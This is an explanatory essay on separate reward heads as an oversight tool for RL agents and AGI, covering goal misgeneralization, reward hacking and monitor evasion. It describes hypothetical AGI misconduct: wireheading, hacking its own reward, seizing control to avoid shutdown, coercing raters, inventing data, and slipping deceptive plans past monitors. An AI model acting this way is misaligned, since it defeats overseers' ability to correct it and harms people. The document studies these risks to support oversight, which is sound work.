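The forecast of expected rewards is the closest of these to reward bars, but it had no labels, because each agent had just one kind of reward. People recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life about half the time, since only its forecast showed negative rewards. For the other three goals they did little better than chance. Without labels, a point for a dot looks the same as a point for a ghost. The study didn't test labelled bars, but its results suggest that labels account for much of the bars' usefulness in identifying an agent's goal.

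Participants were often overconfident. Their ratings of how easy an explanation was to use and how well they understood it did not correlate with their accuracy. An overseer's feeling of understanding a scorecard is therefore poor evidence that they have read it correctly.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder test but has no results yet. A language model that writes code would use one explanation method to try to repair a deliberately broken agent. The method's score would be how well the agent performs after the repair, and the baseline would be a repair attempted with no explanation method.

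Two of the proposed faults show how reward bars might help. The agent is supposed to seek a large treasure worth 10 but settles for a small one worth 1. The cause could be a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, or a training program that caps every reward at 1. If the small treasure is two moves away, the large one is five moves away, and anything the agent collects later is ignored, the wrong discount factor would give the small treasure a bar of 0.30 and the large one a bar of 0.08. With capped rewards, the bars would be 0.99 and 0.96. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, but the difference in the bars suggests which fault to repair.

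It is unclear whether such clues would help in practice. Rachum and colleagues review work on auditing language models in which tools that did well in separate evaluations often failed to help an AI investigator. In another comparison they cite, most methods that looked inside a model did no better than questioning it, given the same budget.

The game experiments are also a weak test of whether separate values could help people audit a highly capable AGI. The participants could see the whole board, knew what every action meant and had at most six kinds of reward to consider. None of the agents was trying to mislead them. A test closer to Byrnes's claim would hide the board, show people only the bars and ask them which plans to stop.

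### When, how and through which concepts

In the two-route example, the agent gets exactly the same meal, but two moves later. Subtracting the food values shows this delay as a loss of 0.154, and a smaller meal could produce the same result.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover the timing by predicting what will happen at each future step. They train predictors for the total over one step, two steps and so on, and then subtract neighbouring totals:

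O_h(s, a) = [Q_h(s, a) − Q_{h−1}(s, a)] / γʰ

Q_h is the expected discounted total up to and including step *h*, where the current action is step 0. Dividing by γʰ removes the discount. This gives 1 unit of food on the third move for the short route and on the fifth move for the longer route.

One test of the method used a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them before it runs out of fuel. Traffic sometimes delays the taxi, and it uses fuel while it waits. In one situation with 10 units of fuel, the method predicted a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first and reach the passenger at about step 18 or later. An ordinary value could show that the second situation was worse, but not that the taxi had changed its plan.

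The predictions were accurate on average, but the worst were far off, especially for actions the taxi wouldn't normally choose. An overseer needs predictions for those actions as a comparison, yet their largest error in the predicted probability of a move averaged 0.78 over ten training runs. Ruggeri and colleagues didn't test whether the extra detail helps people. The method also needs a separate output for every signal at every step, so 20 signals over 40 steps would take 800 outputs. That may be manageable for a taxi, but an AGI's plan could take months and need far more.

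Knowing which rewards an agent expects, and when, wouldn't show how it intends to get them. Suppose an AGI can win its supervisor's approval by writing an honest report or by inventing the data. If it expects the same approval at the same time from both plans, and no other head distinguishes them, every bar comparing the two plans is zero. An accurate honesty head would distinguish them, but only if somebody had thought to include one. The bars also don't show which concepts led a head to its prediction. A high approval value could come from the agent thinking about a grateful customer or about a supervisor who never checks the figures.

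Byrnes's case for the design doesn't require the observer to understand a plan's steps, because the separate predictions show where the plan's value comes from, however many steps it has. Suppose food worth 1 arrives on the eleventh move, and each move of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. At the start, the food predictor outputs 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the other predictors output zero if no other signal is coming. Even if the first ten moves were steps in a mathematical proof that no human can follow, the observer would still see that the plan is attractive because it leads to food. This is an advantage over methods that start from the content of a thought, which become less useful as thoughts become harder to understand.

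An overseer may also want to know how a concept came to be valued. For this, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest combining the bars with methods that find which training experiences most affected each head. They think reward bars may help laypeople understand an agent, but that people need this further information before they can act on what they see. Byrnes has imagined keeping a record as the agent learns. His example was his own habit of reaching for his phone, which he first did to check Twitter and later did without knowing why. The record would link reaching for the phone to Twitter, and Twitter to an innate drive. He was only brainstorming, and said he didn't know whether it could work.

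## Whether behaviour follows the predictors

Someone who reaches for his phone without knowing why may not be weighing anything up. His predictions of approval or amusement could all be accurate and still play no part in causing the movement. How often this could happen in an artificial agent depends on how it uses its critic. Some agents need a critic for every choice, while others use one only during training or have none.

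| Design | What the critic does | Effect of deleting the critic after training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient without a critic | There isn't one | None |
| Policy gradient with the critic as a baseline | Reduces noise in training | None |
| Policy trained through the critic | Determines how training changes the policy | None |
| Choice by highest value | Values every available action | The agent can't choose |
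| Planning | Values each plan the agent considers | The agent can't compare plans properly |

The further down the table a design is, the more its heads can reveal about why the agent does what it does.

### A critic that only steadies training

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. The agent tries an action, adds up the reward that follows, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the total was high. After each action, the policy's parameters move in proportion to:

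(G − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. G is the total reward that followed. The baseline, b(s), is usually the critic's value for the state, so training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less likely if it turned out worse.

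It looks as though the critic helps to decide what the agent learns, but on average it doesn't. To find the baseline's average effect, multiply its part of the update by the probability of each action and add up the results:

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇log π = ∇π / π. The rest follows because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their sum.

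Suppose an agent has one parameter and is equally likely to go left, for a return of 11, or right, for a return of 10. Raising the parameter makes left more likely, and ∇log π is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right.

| Baseline | Update after going left | Update after going right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −44.5 | 45 | 0.25 |

A critic that predicts 100 is very wrong, but the agent still learns on average to go left. The larger updates would make training erratic and might leave a real network with a different policy, but the error doesn't favour either direction. The same is true of each head if the baseline is a sum of separate heads. The policy could therefore learn well even when the heads' predictions are wrong, or learn something else when they are accurate.

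The proof fails if the critic also supplies part of the return. Many methods estimate the return before all the reward has arrived, by adding the critic's value for the state the agent has reached to the reward so far. This is called bootstrapping. That state depends on the action, so errors in its value no longer cancel. If the critic overrates the state on the right by 2, the agent learns from returns of 11 and 12, and the average update becomes −0.25, towards the right. Even then, the critic affects only training. MacGlashan and colleagues accordingly say that reading the separate values is less informative when the policy learns from the returns it actually received, and they list this as a limitation of their method.

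Some training uses no critic. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average score serves as the baseline. If two of four answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. The company DeepSeek used GRPO again in 2025 to train its reasoning model R1.

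A model trained this way has no predictions of future reward for an overseer to read. If a reward model with separate heads, such as ArmoRM, scored the answers during training, its heads would show why an answer scored well. But the chatbot usually answers users without running the reward model, so those heads don't show what the chatbot is aiming at.

### An actor and a critic that disagree

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested an actor and its critic separately in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method with a critic. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

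When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

To find out what the critic had learned, the team compared the values it gave to 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the image regions that affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

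They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

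The coin was the only source of reward in CoinRun, so this critic was in effect a single head labelled "coin". An overseer who read it at the wall would have wrongly concluded that a coin was there and that the agent would stay. More varied training might have corrected the head. But as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent whose critic had learned the true values could still pursue the wrong goal if its actor and critic differed.

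### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gives a general reason to expect a policy's aims to differ from its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes an agent, but that the agent won't necessarily come to want reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since training has never strengthened thoughts about pressing it. He expects a clever robot to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

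Turner answers the common objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the agent gets rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people care more about other things. Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon die.

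If he is right, a label such as "food" can accurately describe what shaped a policy but not what the policy now aims at. The CoinRun agent fits his argument well, since going right had always led to the coin in training.

The argument's scope is less clear. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a world-model, such as PPO, although Turner suggests in the essay itself that its main lessons hold more generally. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Seth Herd answered that Turner's claim doesn't cover people, because they use a world-model at least some of the time, particularly for important decisions. Herd, who led the 2021 study of a brain model that considers one plan at a time, expects that the AGIs whose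 safety matters most will pursue reward even more than people do, unless somebody carefully builds them not to.

Byrnes's view lies between these. Turner's essay quotes Byrnes's earlier complaint that even experts talk sloppily, as if agents planned to maximise their future reward. But Byrnes would soften Turner's conclusion to say only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. In his model, an agent keeps or drops a plan according to a learned estimate, which comes largely from past reward but can differ from the reward the plan would actually bring, as in his example of cocaine.

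If an agent consults a critic while it thinks, Turner's argument is a reason to read the critic instead of the reward formula. The agent uses the critic's output, not the formula's description of what would reward it, to decide whether to keep considering a plan. *Human preferences as RL critic values* goes further and argues that a critic may largely govern human behaviour. If so, the critic would be a much simpler place to read or edit an agent's values than the tangled concepts and habits in the rest of the system.

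### Measuring a component's influence

MacGlashan and colleagues adapted the SAC algorithm to have separate heads. For each situation, SAC's training calculates how a small change in the policy's action would change the critic's value, then adjusts the policy to raise that value. Apart from the bonus for unpredictability, the policy learns about reward only from the critic, so every head with a nonzero weight helps shape the policy.

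The size of a head's prediction doesn't show how much it shapes the policy. Suppose an agent expects 5 units of food at home however fast it walks there. The food head will have the largest value on the scorecard, but food gives the agent no reason to prefer one speed to another. If there were only two possible actions, an overseer could discover this by subtracting the food head's prediction for one from its prediction for the other. A robot that can set several motors to any strength has infinitely many alternatives, and it isn't obvious which to use for the comparison.

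MacGlashan and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call influence. In its ideal form, it is the distance between the best policy's action and the action that would be best if the reward lacked one component. Calculating this would require finding a new best policy for every component, so they approximate it by taking a single step of improvement from the present action, once with the component and once without:

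I_i = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Q is the total value and Q₋ᵢ is the total without component *i*. The gradient, ∇ₐ, gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the value fastest, and how steeply it would rise. The double bars measure how much the gradient changes when component *i* is removed. The step size, λ, cancels if each influence is expressed as a share of the sum of all influences.

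Because the total is a weighted sum, removing component *i* takes away only its own slope, so its influence is its weight times how steeply its value changes around the chosen action. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three components. One has a large value but almost no influence, because its value is nearly the same for every action. Another has little influence because the third outweighs it, and without the third the policy would move to a quite different action.

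The approximation can be misleading when two components favour opposite actions. Suppose an agent chooses a walking speed *a* between 0 and 1, its food head gives −4(a − 1)², and its pain head, counted as negative, gives −a². Food alone would favour a speed of 1 and pain alone a speed of 0, and the total is highest at 0.8. Removing food would change the speed by 0.8, while removing pain would change it by only 0.2. But the slopes at 0.8 are 1.6 and −1.6, so the formula gives food and pain equal influence. The slopes have to cancel at the best speed, because otherwise a slightly different speed would be better. Real policies rarely choose exactly the best action, and there are usually more than two components, but small differences in influence still shouldn't be taken too seriously.

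The measure also covers only small changes. A robot standing well back from a pit gains nothing from stepping slightly further away, so by this measure its penalty for falling has almost no influence, even though the penalty may be what stops it from jumping in.

For most of one recorded attempt at the walking task with obstacles, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty became dominant twice, first when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit. Once the robot had steadied itself, the forward reward became dominant again. The second time, an obstacle stopped the robot, and the penalty stayed dominant for the rest of the attempt. MacGlashan and colleagues infer that a robot that can't move forward prefers standing to falling, and that if the obstacle is passable, the agent may need to explore more in training.

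MacGlashan and colleagues also tracked influence while agents learned to play Lunar Lander, averaging over ten training runs. The penalty for crashing had a lot of influence at first and less later, which suggests that the agents began by learning not to crash. The reward for landing had hardly any influence at the start. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, and the researchers suspect the agents relied on them too much. Juozapaitis and colleagues had also traced one of their lander's choices to shaping rewards.

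Influence still measures only how the critic's values would change the policy if training continued, which doesn't always match what the finished policy does. Once SAC's training stops, the policy runs without the critic, and in an unfamiliar situation it could depart from the critic's values, as the CoinRun agent did.

### Choices computed from labelled predictions

An agent that has no separate policy and always takes the action with the highest value can't depart from its critic in this way. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build such an agent so that its values come only from labelled predictions:

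Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F is a list of heads, each predicting the future total of one feature that people chose for its meaning, such as fuel use or damage to a particular base. A second network, C, combines their predictions into a single value. C never receives the original state, so anything that affects a choice has to pass through the heads.

C learns from the reward how to combine the heads, so they don't have to correspond to parts of the reward. Each head learns on-policy and only from its own feature. Training C leaves the heads unchanged, which removes the incentive for leakage that joint training creates in concept bottleneck models.

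C can be any smooth function, so the separate differences may no longer add up to the difference in value. Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the rejected action's predictions to the preferred action's and adds up each head's contribution along the way. Suppose C multiplies predicted food by the chance of safety. The preferred action offers 3 units of food with a 0.8 chance of safety, for a value of 2.4, and the rejected action offers 1 unit with a 0.6 chance, for a value of 0.6. Food contributes the average safety times the difference in food, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Safety contributes the average food times the difference in safety, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Together they equal the difference in value, 1.8.

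The total is exact, but the split between food and safety depends on the order in which they are changed. Changing food first and safety second would credit food with 1.2 and safety with 0.6. Changing both together is a reasonable convention, but an overseer should remember that the split depends on that choice.

Lin and colleagues trained their agents on Lunar Lander, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built inside StarCraft II. They ran each kind of agent ten times. On the first two tasks, the agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary Q-learning agents, and they needed about as much experience. In Tug of War, an agent with 17 heads won nearly every game against its training opponent. An ordinary agent with the same narrow layer of 17 numbers, but no training to give each number a particular meaning,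 consistently failed to learn. The heads' errors were small by the end of training.

The explanations uncovered some faults. When the cart was near the right-hand edge of the track, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image state, near the left-hand edge, it should have pushed right. It pushed left again, and the explanation was almost entirely about the pole's angle. The agent had evidently not learned how dangerous the left-hand edge was, probably because it had rarely been there.

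In one game of Tug of War, the agent faced an unfamiliar opponent with a large force in the bottom lane. It had the resources to defend but bought only one building and lost. Its heads predicted that a stronger defence would protect the bottom base, but the damage it expected to do in the top lane with the resources it saved counted for more. The agent had never lost to such an attack in training, so the fault was probably in how C weighed the predictions. An overseer who saw only the heads would have known that the agent foresaw the benefit of defending, but not why it didn't defend.

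The main drawback is that someone has to choose features that are meaningful to people and contain enough information to work out the value. A single feature equal to the reward would contain enough information but explain nothing. Lin and colleagues think that the effort is often worthwhile and that suitable features already exist in many applications. For an AGI, a missing feature would be a serious problem, because the agent would either perform badly or, if the heads leaked, get the missing information through a head labelled as something else.

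Training is also circular, since the heads predict the results of choices that depend on the heads. Lin and colleagues prove that learning converges if tables store all the values, the features are informative enough, and the agent waits long enough between updates to its targets. They have no such proof for neural networks, but there is none for ordinary deep Q-learning either. They hadn't yet tested their explanations on users.

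### Plans, habits and options that never come up

A planning agent uses its world-model to imagine where each option leads and then evaluates the result. If it imagines only the first few steps, it adds the reward it expects during those steps to the critic's value for the last state it imagined. An overseer has to do the same for each component. In the food-and-pain example, when an agent at A imagines going to B and then C, the heads at C predict food but no pain, because the pain comes earlier, during the move from B to C. The plan's scorecard has to include the pain that the world-model predicts for that move.

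Byrnes's design is close to this, since valence determines whether each thought is kept or dropped. In the 2021 scheme, a change in any head immediately changes a thought's value. That isn't always true in his model of the brain. When the Steering Subsystem uses the valence head's guess, the other scorecard entries don't affect whether the thought survives, so the old valence guess could keep a person going even if the approval head fell to zero. A designer who wants the labels to explain an AGI's choices should therefore compute valence from the labelled heads instead of training a separate valence head alongside them.

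Neither version covers habits, because they can run without input from the critic. Byrnes responds in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* that a habit whose reward had been removed would seem unappealing as soon as the agent thought about it, and that an AGI would have to consider a clever new plan before carrying it out.

An agent's behaviour plausibly follows its predictors the first time it uses a plan, but a plan that works often enough can become a habit. Suppose an AGI in a hurry skips a safety check after weighing the time saved, then does the same on the next hundred occasions. If skipping the check becomes automatic, the AGI may keep doing it after its programmers remove the reward for speed, even if no predictor rates the decision highly. An overseer could catch this by keeping the predictors' scores from the first few occasions, when the AGI was still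 deciding.

The scorecard also covers only thoughts the policy brings up. If an AGI never thinks of asking for permission, its scorecard for going ahead may look innocent, and there will be no scorecard for asking.

### Testing whether a readout matters

We can test directly whether an agent's behaviour depends on a head by changing the head's output and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The two routes to the food provide a simple test. The agent takes the longer route because its 0.656 of food is worth more than the short route's 0.81 of food minus 0.45 of pain.

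| Change to the heads | Predicted choice |
|---|---|
| None | Longer route |
| Remove the pain head | Short route |
| Multiply pain by 0.4 | Longer route |
| Multiply pain by 0.3 | Short route |
| Add 0.2 of pain to the longer route | Longer route |
| Add 0.3 of pain to the longer route | Short route |

The small changes make the test harder for a faulty explanation to pass. Many faulty explanations could predict that an agent will care less about a painful route when it no longer predicts pain, but the scorecard also predicts that the choice should switch at a pain weight of about 0.34. If the agent switches at 0.1 instead, something other than these heads must be making the longer route attractive.

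An agent that never switches may be acting out of habit. Psychologists test for habits similarly, by making a reward worthless and observing whether the animal still works for it. An overseer could compare a route the agent has taken a thousand times with one it has just discovered. If the agent switches only on the new route, the scorecard explains its planning but not its routine behaviour. As a further check, the overseer could change a head used only for monitoring, which should have no effect on behaviour.

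The test must use a situation in which different explanations predict different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such situations distinguishing, and gives an example from a maze game where the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it doesn't need.

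If a policy runs without its critic, changing one of the critic's heads after training will not affect its behaviour, so the change has to be made during training. MacGlashan and colleagues made such a change when they investigated why some of their walking robots learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic predicted almost no progress. This suggested that the penalty was deterring attempts to walk. The team started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten training runs, these robots made significantly more early progress than robots trained with a constant weight, as expected from this explanation.

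A head can pass all these tests and still have a misleading label if its output carries other information, as the tumour grade output did in the cancer example. An engineer can check for this by replacing the head's output with the correct value for its label. If the food head already predicted the right amount of food and the replacement still changes the agent's choices, the agent was using something in the output besides food.

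## What happens when the agent optimises against its own predictors

An agent that chooses every plan by its heads' predictions is the easiest kind to read, but it is also the most likely to exploit the heads' errors. It keeps searching for thoughts that score well, and a thought can score well either because it is good or because a head's prediction is wrong.

Byrnes describes the Thought Generator and the Thought Assessors as adversaries because the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with a high valence, while each Thought Assessor learns to predict its own innate signal. When his boss once yelled at him, Byrnes badly wanted not to cry, but his Thought Assessors predicted crying, and he cried. He can bring on a few tears by picturing kittens shivering in the rain, but he can't set the Thought Assessors' outputs at will.

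He thinks a brain needs this separation. Suppose the same objective, a higher valence, trained both the policy and the critic, and the critic's score for a plan included a constant, *b*. The policy would have to find another plan to raise the score, but the critic could simply increase *b*. After 100 increases of 0.5, every plan would score 50 points more, including staring at a wall. A critic that learns from its prediction errors can't do this, because a score of 50 followed by no reward produces an error of −50, which lowers *b*.

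Byrnes calls the first outcome wireheading. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains, and some pressed it for 24 hours without stopping to eat. He argues that a brain with a shared objective would wirehead almost immediately. He guesses that someone whose brain rated every thought as superb would seem to be having a manic episode, though he says he is no expert on mania.

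Separate training signals stop the policy from changing the predictors, but the policy can still find thoughts for which their predictions are wrong. Byrnes sees motivated reasoning in people as one result of this.

### The best-looking of a thousand plans

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans that are all worth exactly zero. Its critic's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent picks the plan with the highest score. Each plan has a 0.135 per cent chance of scoring above 3σ, so there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one does. On average, the highest score is about 3.2σ, all of it error.

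| Worthless plans considered | Average score of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. Searching still helps when some plans really are better than others. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6σ. On average, its true value is half of that, which is still much better than the agent would get by choosing at random.

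With separate heads, most of the error in the best-looking plan's score comes from the least accurate heads. Suppose again that the plans are worthless, and that the errors have standard deviations of 0.3 for the food head and 0.1 for the pain head. If these errors are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.32, and the best-looking plan scores about 1.02. Each head contributes to that score in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, so about 0.92 comes from overestimated food and 0.10 from underestimated pain. The scorecard would correctly show that the agent likes the plan because of food, even though the plan would not produce any.

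If the agent can safely try the plan and gets no food, that result will correct the food predictor. This doesn't help if the plan does irreversible damage the first time the agent tries it.

### Over-optimising a learned reward model

In the examples so far, considering more plans never makes the chosen plan worse on average, but more optimisation against a learned reward model can make the result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They optimised a language model against a second, imperfect reward model, the proxy, and tracked the gold score.

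*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score rose at first, in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far the language model's outputs had moved from where they started. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best-looking of 1,000 plans is best-of-n sampling with *n* = 1,000.

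*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the gold score as:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at *d* = e^(α/β). If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the score would peak at 1.36 when *d* was 2.7 and return to its starting level when *d* was 7.4. The proxy score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score wouldn't know when to stop.

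*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with only three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49 per cent each, and the third has a probability of 2 per cent. The proxy is 0.6 times an answer's true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. To complete the example with made-up scores, suppose the true qualities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the third answer has the irrelevant feature. The proxy scores are then 0.36, 0.24 and 0.46. Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ), where *r* is its proxy score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

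| Strength of optimisation (1/λ) | Best answer | Second-best answer | Rare, bad answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 71% | 21% | 8% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.45 | 0.17 |

At first the proxy is useful because it mostly has to distinguish between the two common answers. Strong optimisation then finds the rare answer that the proxy overrates. Similarly, a predictor head could pass a test on an agent's ordinary plans but fail on those found by a longer search. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy score correlates with real quality early in training but not once the outputs become unfamiliar.

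Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. It cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true reward could improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common. The paper also reports a case in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking wording, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. An overseer who trusted the score's name would have wrongly concluded that the system's reasoning had greatly improved.

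It would help to know how much more training data a head needs to withstand a given amount of search, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean law for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws* studies that question and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

Other researchers try to make the proxy harder to exploit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward. It also cites earlier work that averaged the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors. Averaging the outputs of four copies of a head would halve the standard deviation of the error if the copies' errors were independent, so the best-looking of 1,000 worthless plans would score 1.6σ instead of 3.2σ. If half the variance of the errors were common to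 all four copies, the best-looking plan would still score about 2.6σ.

### Monitoring-only heads under pressure

A monitoring-only head has no weight in the agent's choices, so its errors don't raise a plan's score. The search can still select for those errors indirectly if they correlate with errors that do raise the score. If the correlation is ρ, the head's average error on the best-looking of 1,000 worthless plans is 3.2ρ times the standard deviation of its errors. The head is therefore as accurate on that plan as on any other when ρ is zero, but off by an average of 1.6 standard deviations when ρ is 0.5.

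The heads' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Suppose the same people supply the training ratings for an approval head, which has a weight, and an honesty head, which doesn't. A report that fools these people gets high ratings for both, so an agent searching for approval will come across reports that the honesty head gets wrong. Training the honesty head on a separate network with different raters should reduce the correlation, though both heads might still misjudge something absent from both heads' training data.

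Even a monitor with independent errors becomes less reassuring when the agent searches hard. Suppose the monitor misses one deceptive plan in 100 and never gives a false alarm. If 1 per cent of plans are deceptive, about one in 10,000 of the plans that pass will be deceptive. But if deception works well and half the plans the agent settles on are deceptive, about one in 100 of those that pass will be.

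Developers also select for plans that a monitor misses if they discard every plan that sets it off, or retrain the agent whenever one does. Experiments with other kinds of monitor have found that training a system against one can teach it to misbehave undetected.

The safety heads that Byrnes proposes would face this pressure from the start, because he wants them to influence the agent. An honesty head with a weight makes honest plans more attractive to the agent, but it does the same for dishonest plans that it mistakenly scores as honest. A designer could check the first head by training a second honesty head on different data and giving it no weight.

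### Trusting the heads of a very capable agent

Suppose a very powerful AGI's learned predictors indicate that a plan almost certainly won't violate human norms. Byrnes says that whether to trust this prediction is essentially the problem of inner alignment. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series, defines an AGI as inner-aligned if its learned value for a plan agrees with the reward the plan would bring. Outer alignment means that the reward code gives high rewards for what the designer wanted. An AGI with both would be trying to do what its designer intended.

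A norm head that was right about every plan would be a learned value function that was right about one part of the reward. If all the heads were right, their weighted sum would be right too, and the agent would be inner-aligned by Byrnes's definition. But an inner-aligned agent could still have inaccurate heads, because their errors can cancel in the total, as when predicted food and predicted pain are both too high by 0.2. Trusting every label therefore requires a little more than inner alignment.

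Separate heads make the learned goals easier to inspect, but many different value functions can still fit the same history of rewards and disagree about new plans, as the food heads that learned about cake and parties did. This is a major obstacle to inner alignment. Byrnes's examples of new plans include creating an invention, killing the AGI's operator and opening a wormhole to another dimension. The heads can only match parts of such a plan to parts of familiar ones. Byrnes concludes that the heads are most prone to error when the AGI has new ideas.

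Elsewhere, Byrnes describes a less demanding goal. An AGI could do nothing whenever its best available action had a negative value. Its heads could then badly misjudge many good plans, provided that every catastrophic plan scored below zero. One head that recognised every possible catastrophe would be enough, but Byrnes says it would have to do this "magically". An AGI that considers a great many plans will find any catastrophic plan that the head fails to recognise.

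### Neither perfect nor frozen

An AGI with perfectly accurate heads would be strongly attracted to hacking into its own Steering Subsystem and setting the valence as high as possible, because nothing else would bring as much reward. But if inner alignment means accurate predictions, an AGI whose heads didn't predict this reward would be inner-misaligned. Byrnes avoids this dilemma by judging an update to the heads by whether it brings the AGI's goals closer to what the designer intended. He counts an update that makes secret hacking attractive as bad, even though it improves the predictions.

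He warns that a wireheading AGI could be dangerous. Before it started wireheading, it would realise that people might shut it down and repair the fault, so it would have a reason to seize control first.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) treats wireheading as a case of specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way that nobody wanted. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the AGI could kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. Because such plans would earn reward, continued learning trains the predictors to rate them highly.

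Freezing the heads would stop this, but the AGI would still be learning about the world, and the concepts its heads rely on would change. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years. It then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and no longer values people's lives more than it values rocks. A person who meets a strange new idea can keep consulting their innate social reactions to it, but frozen heads get no new signals.

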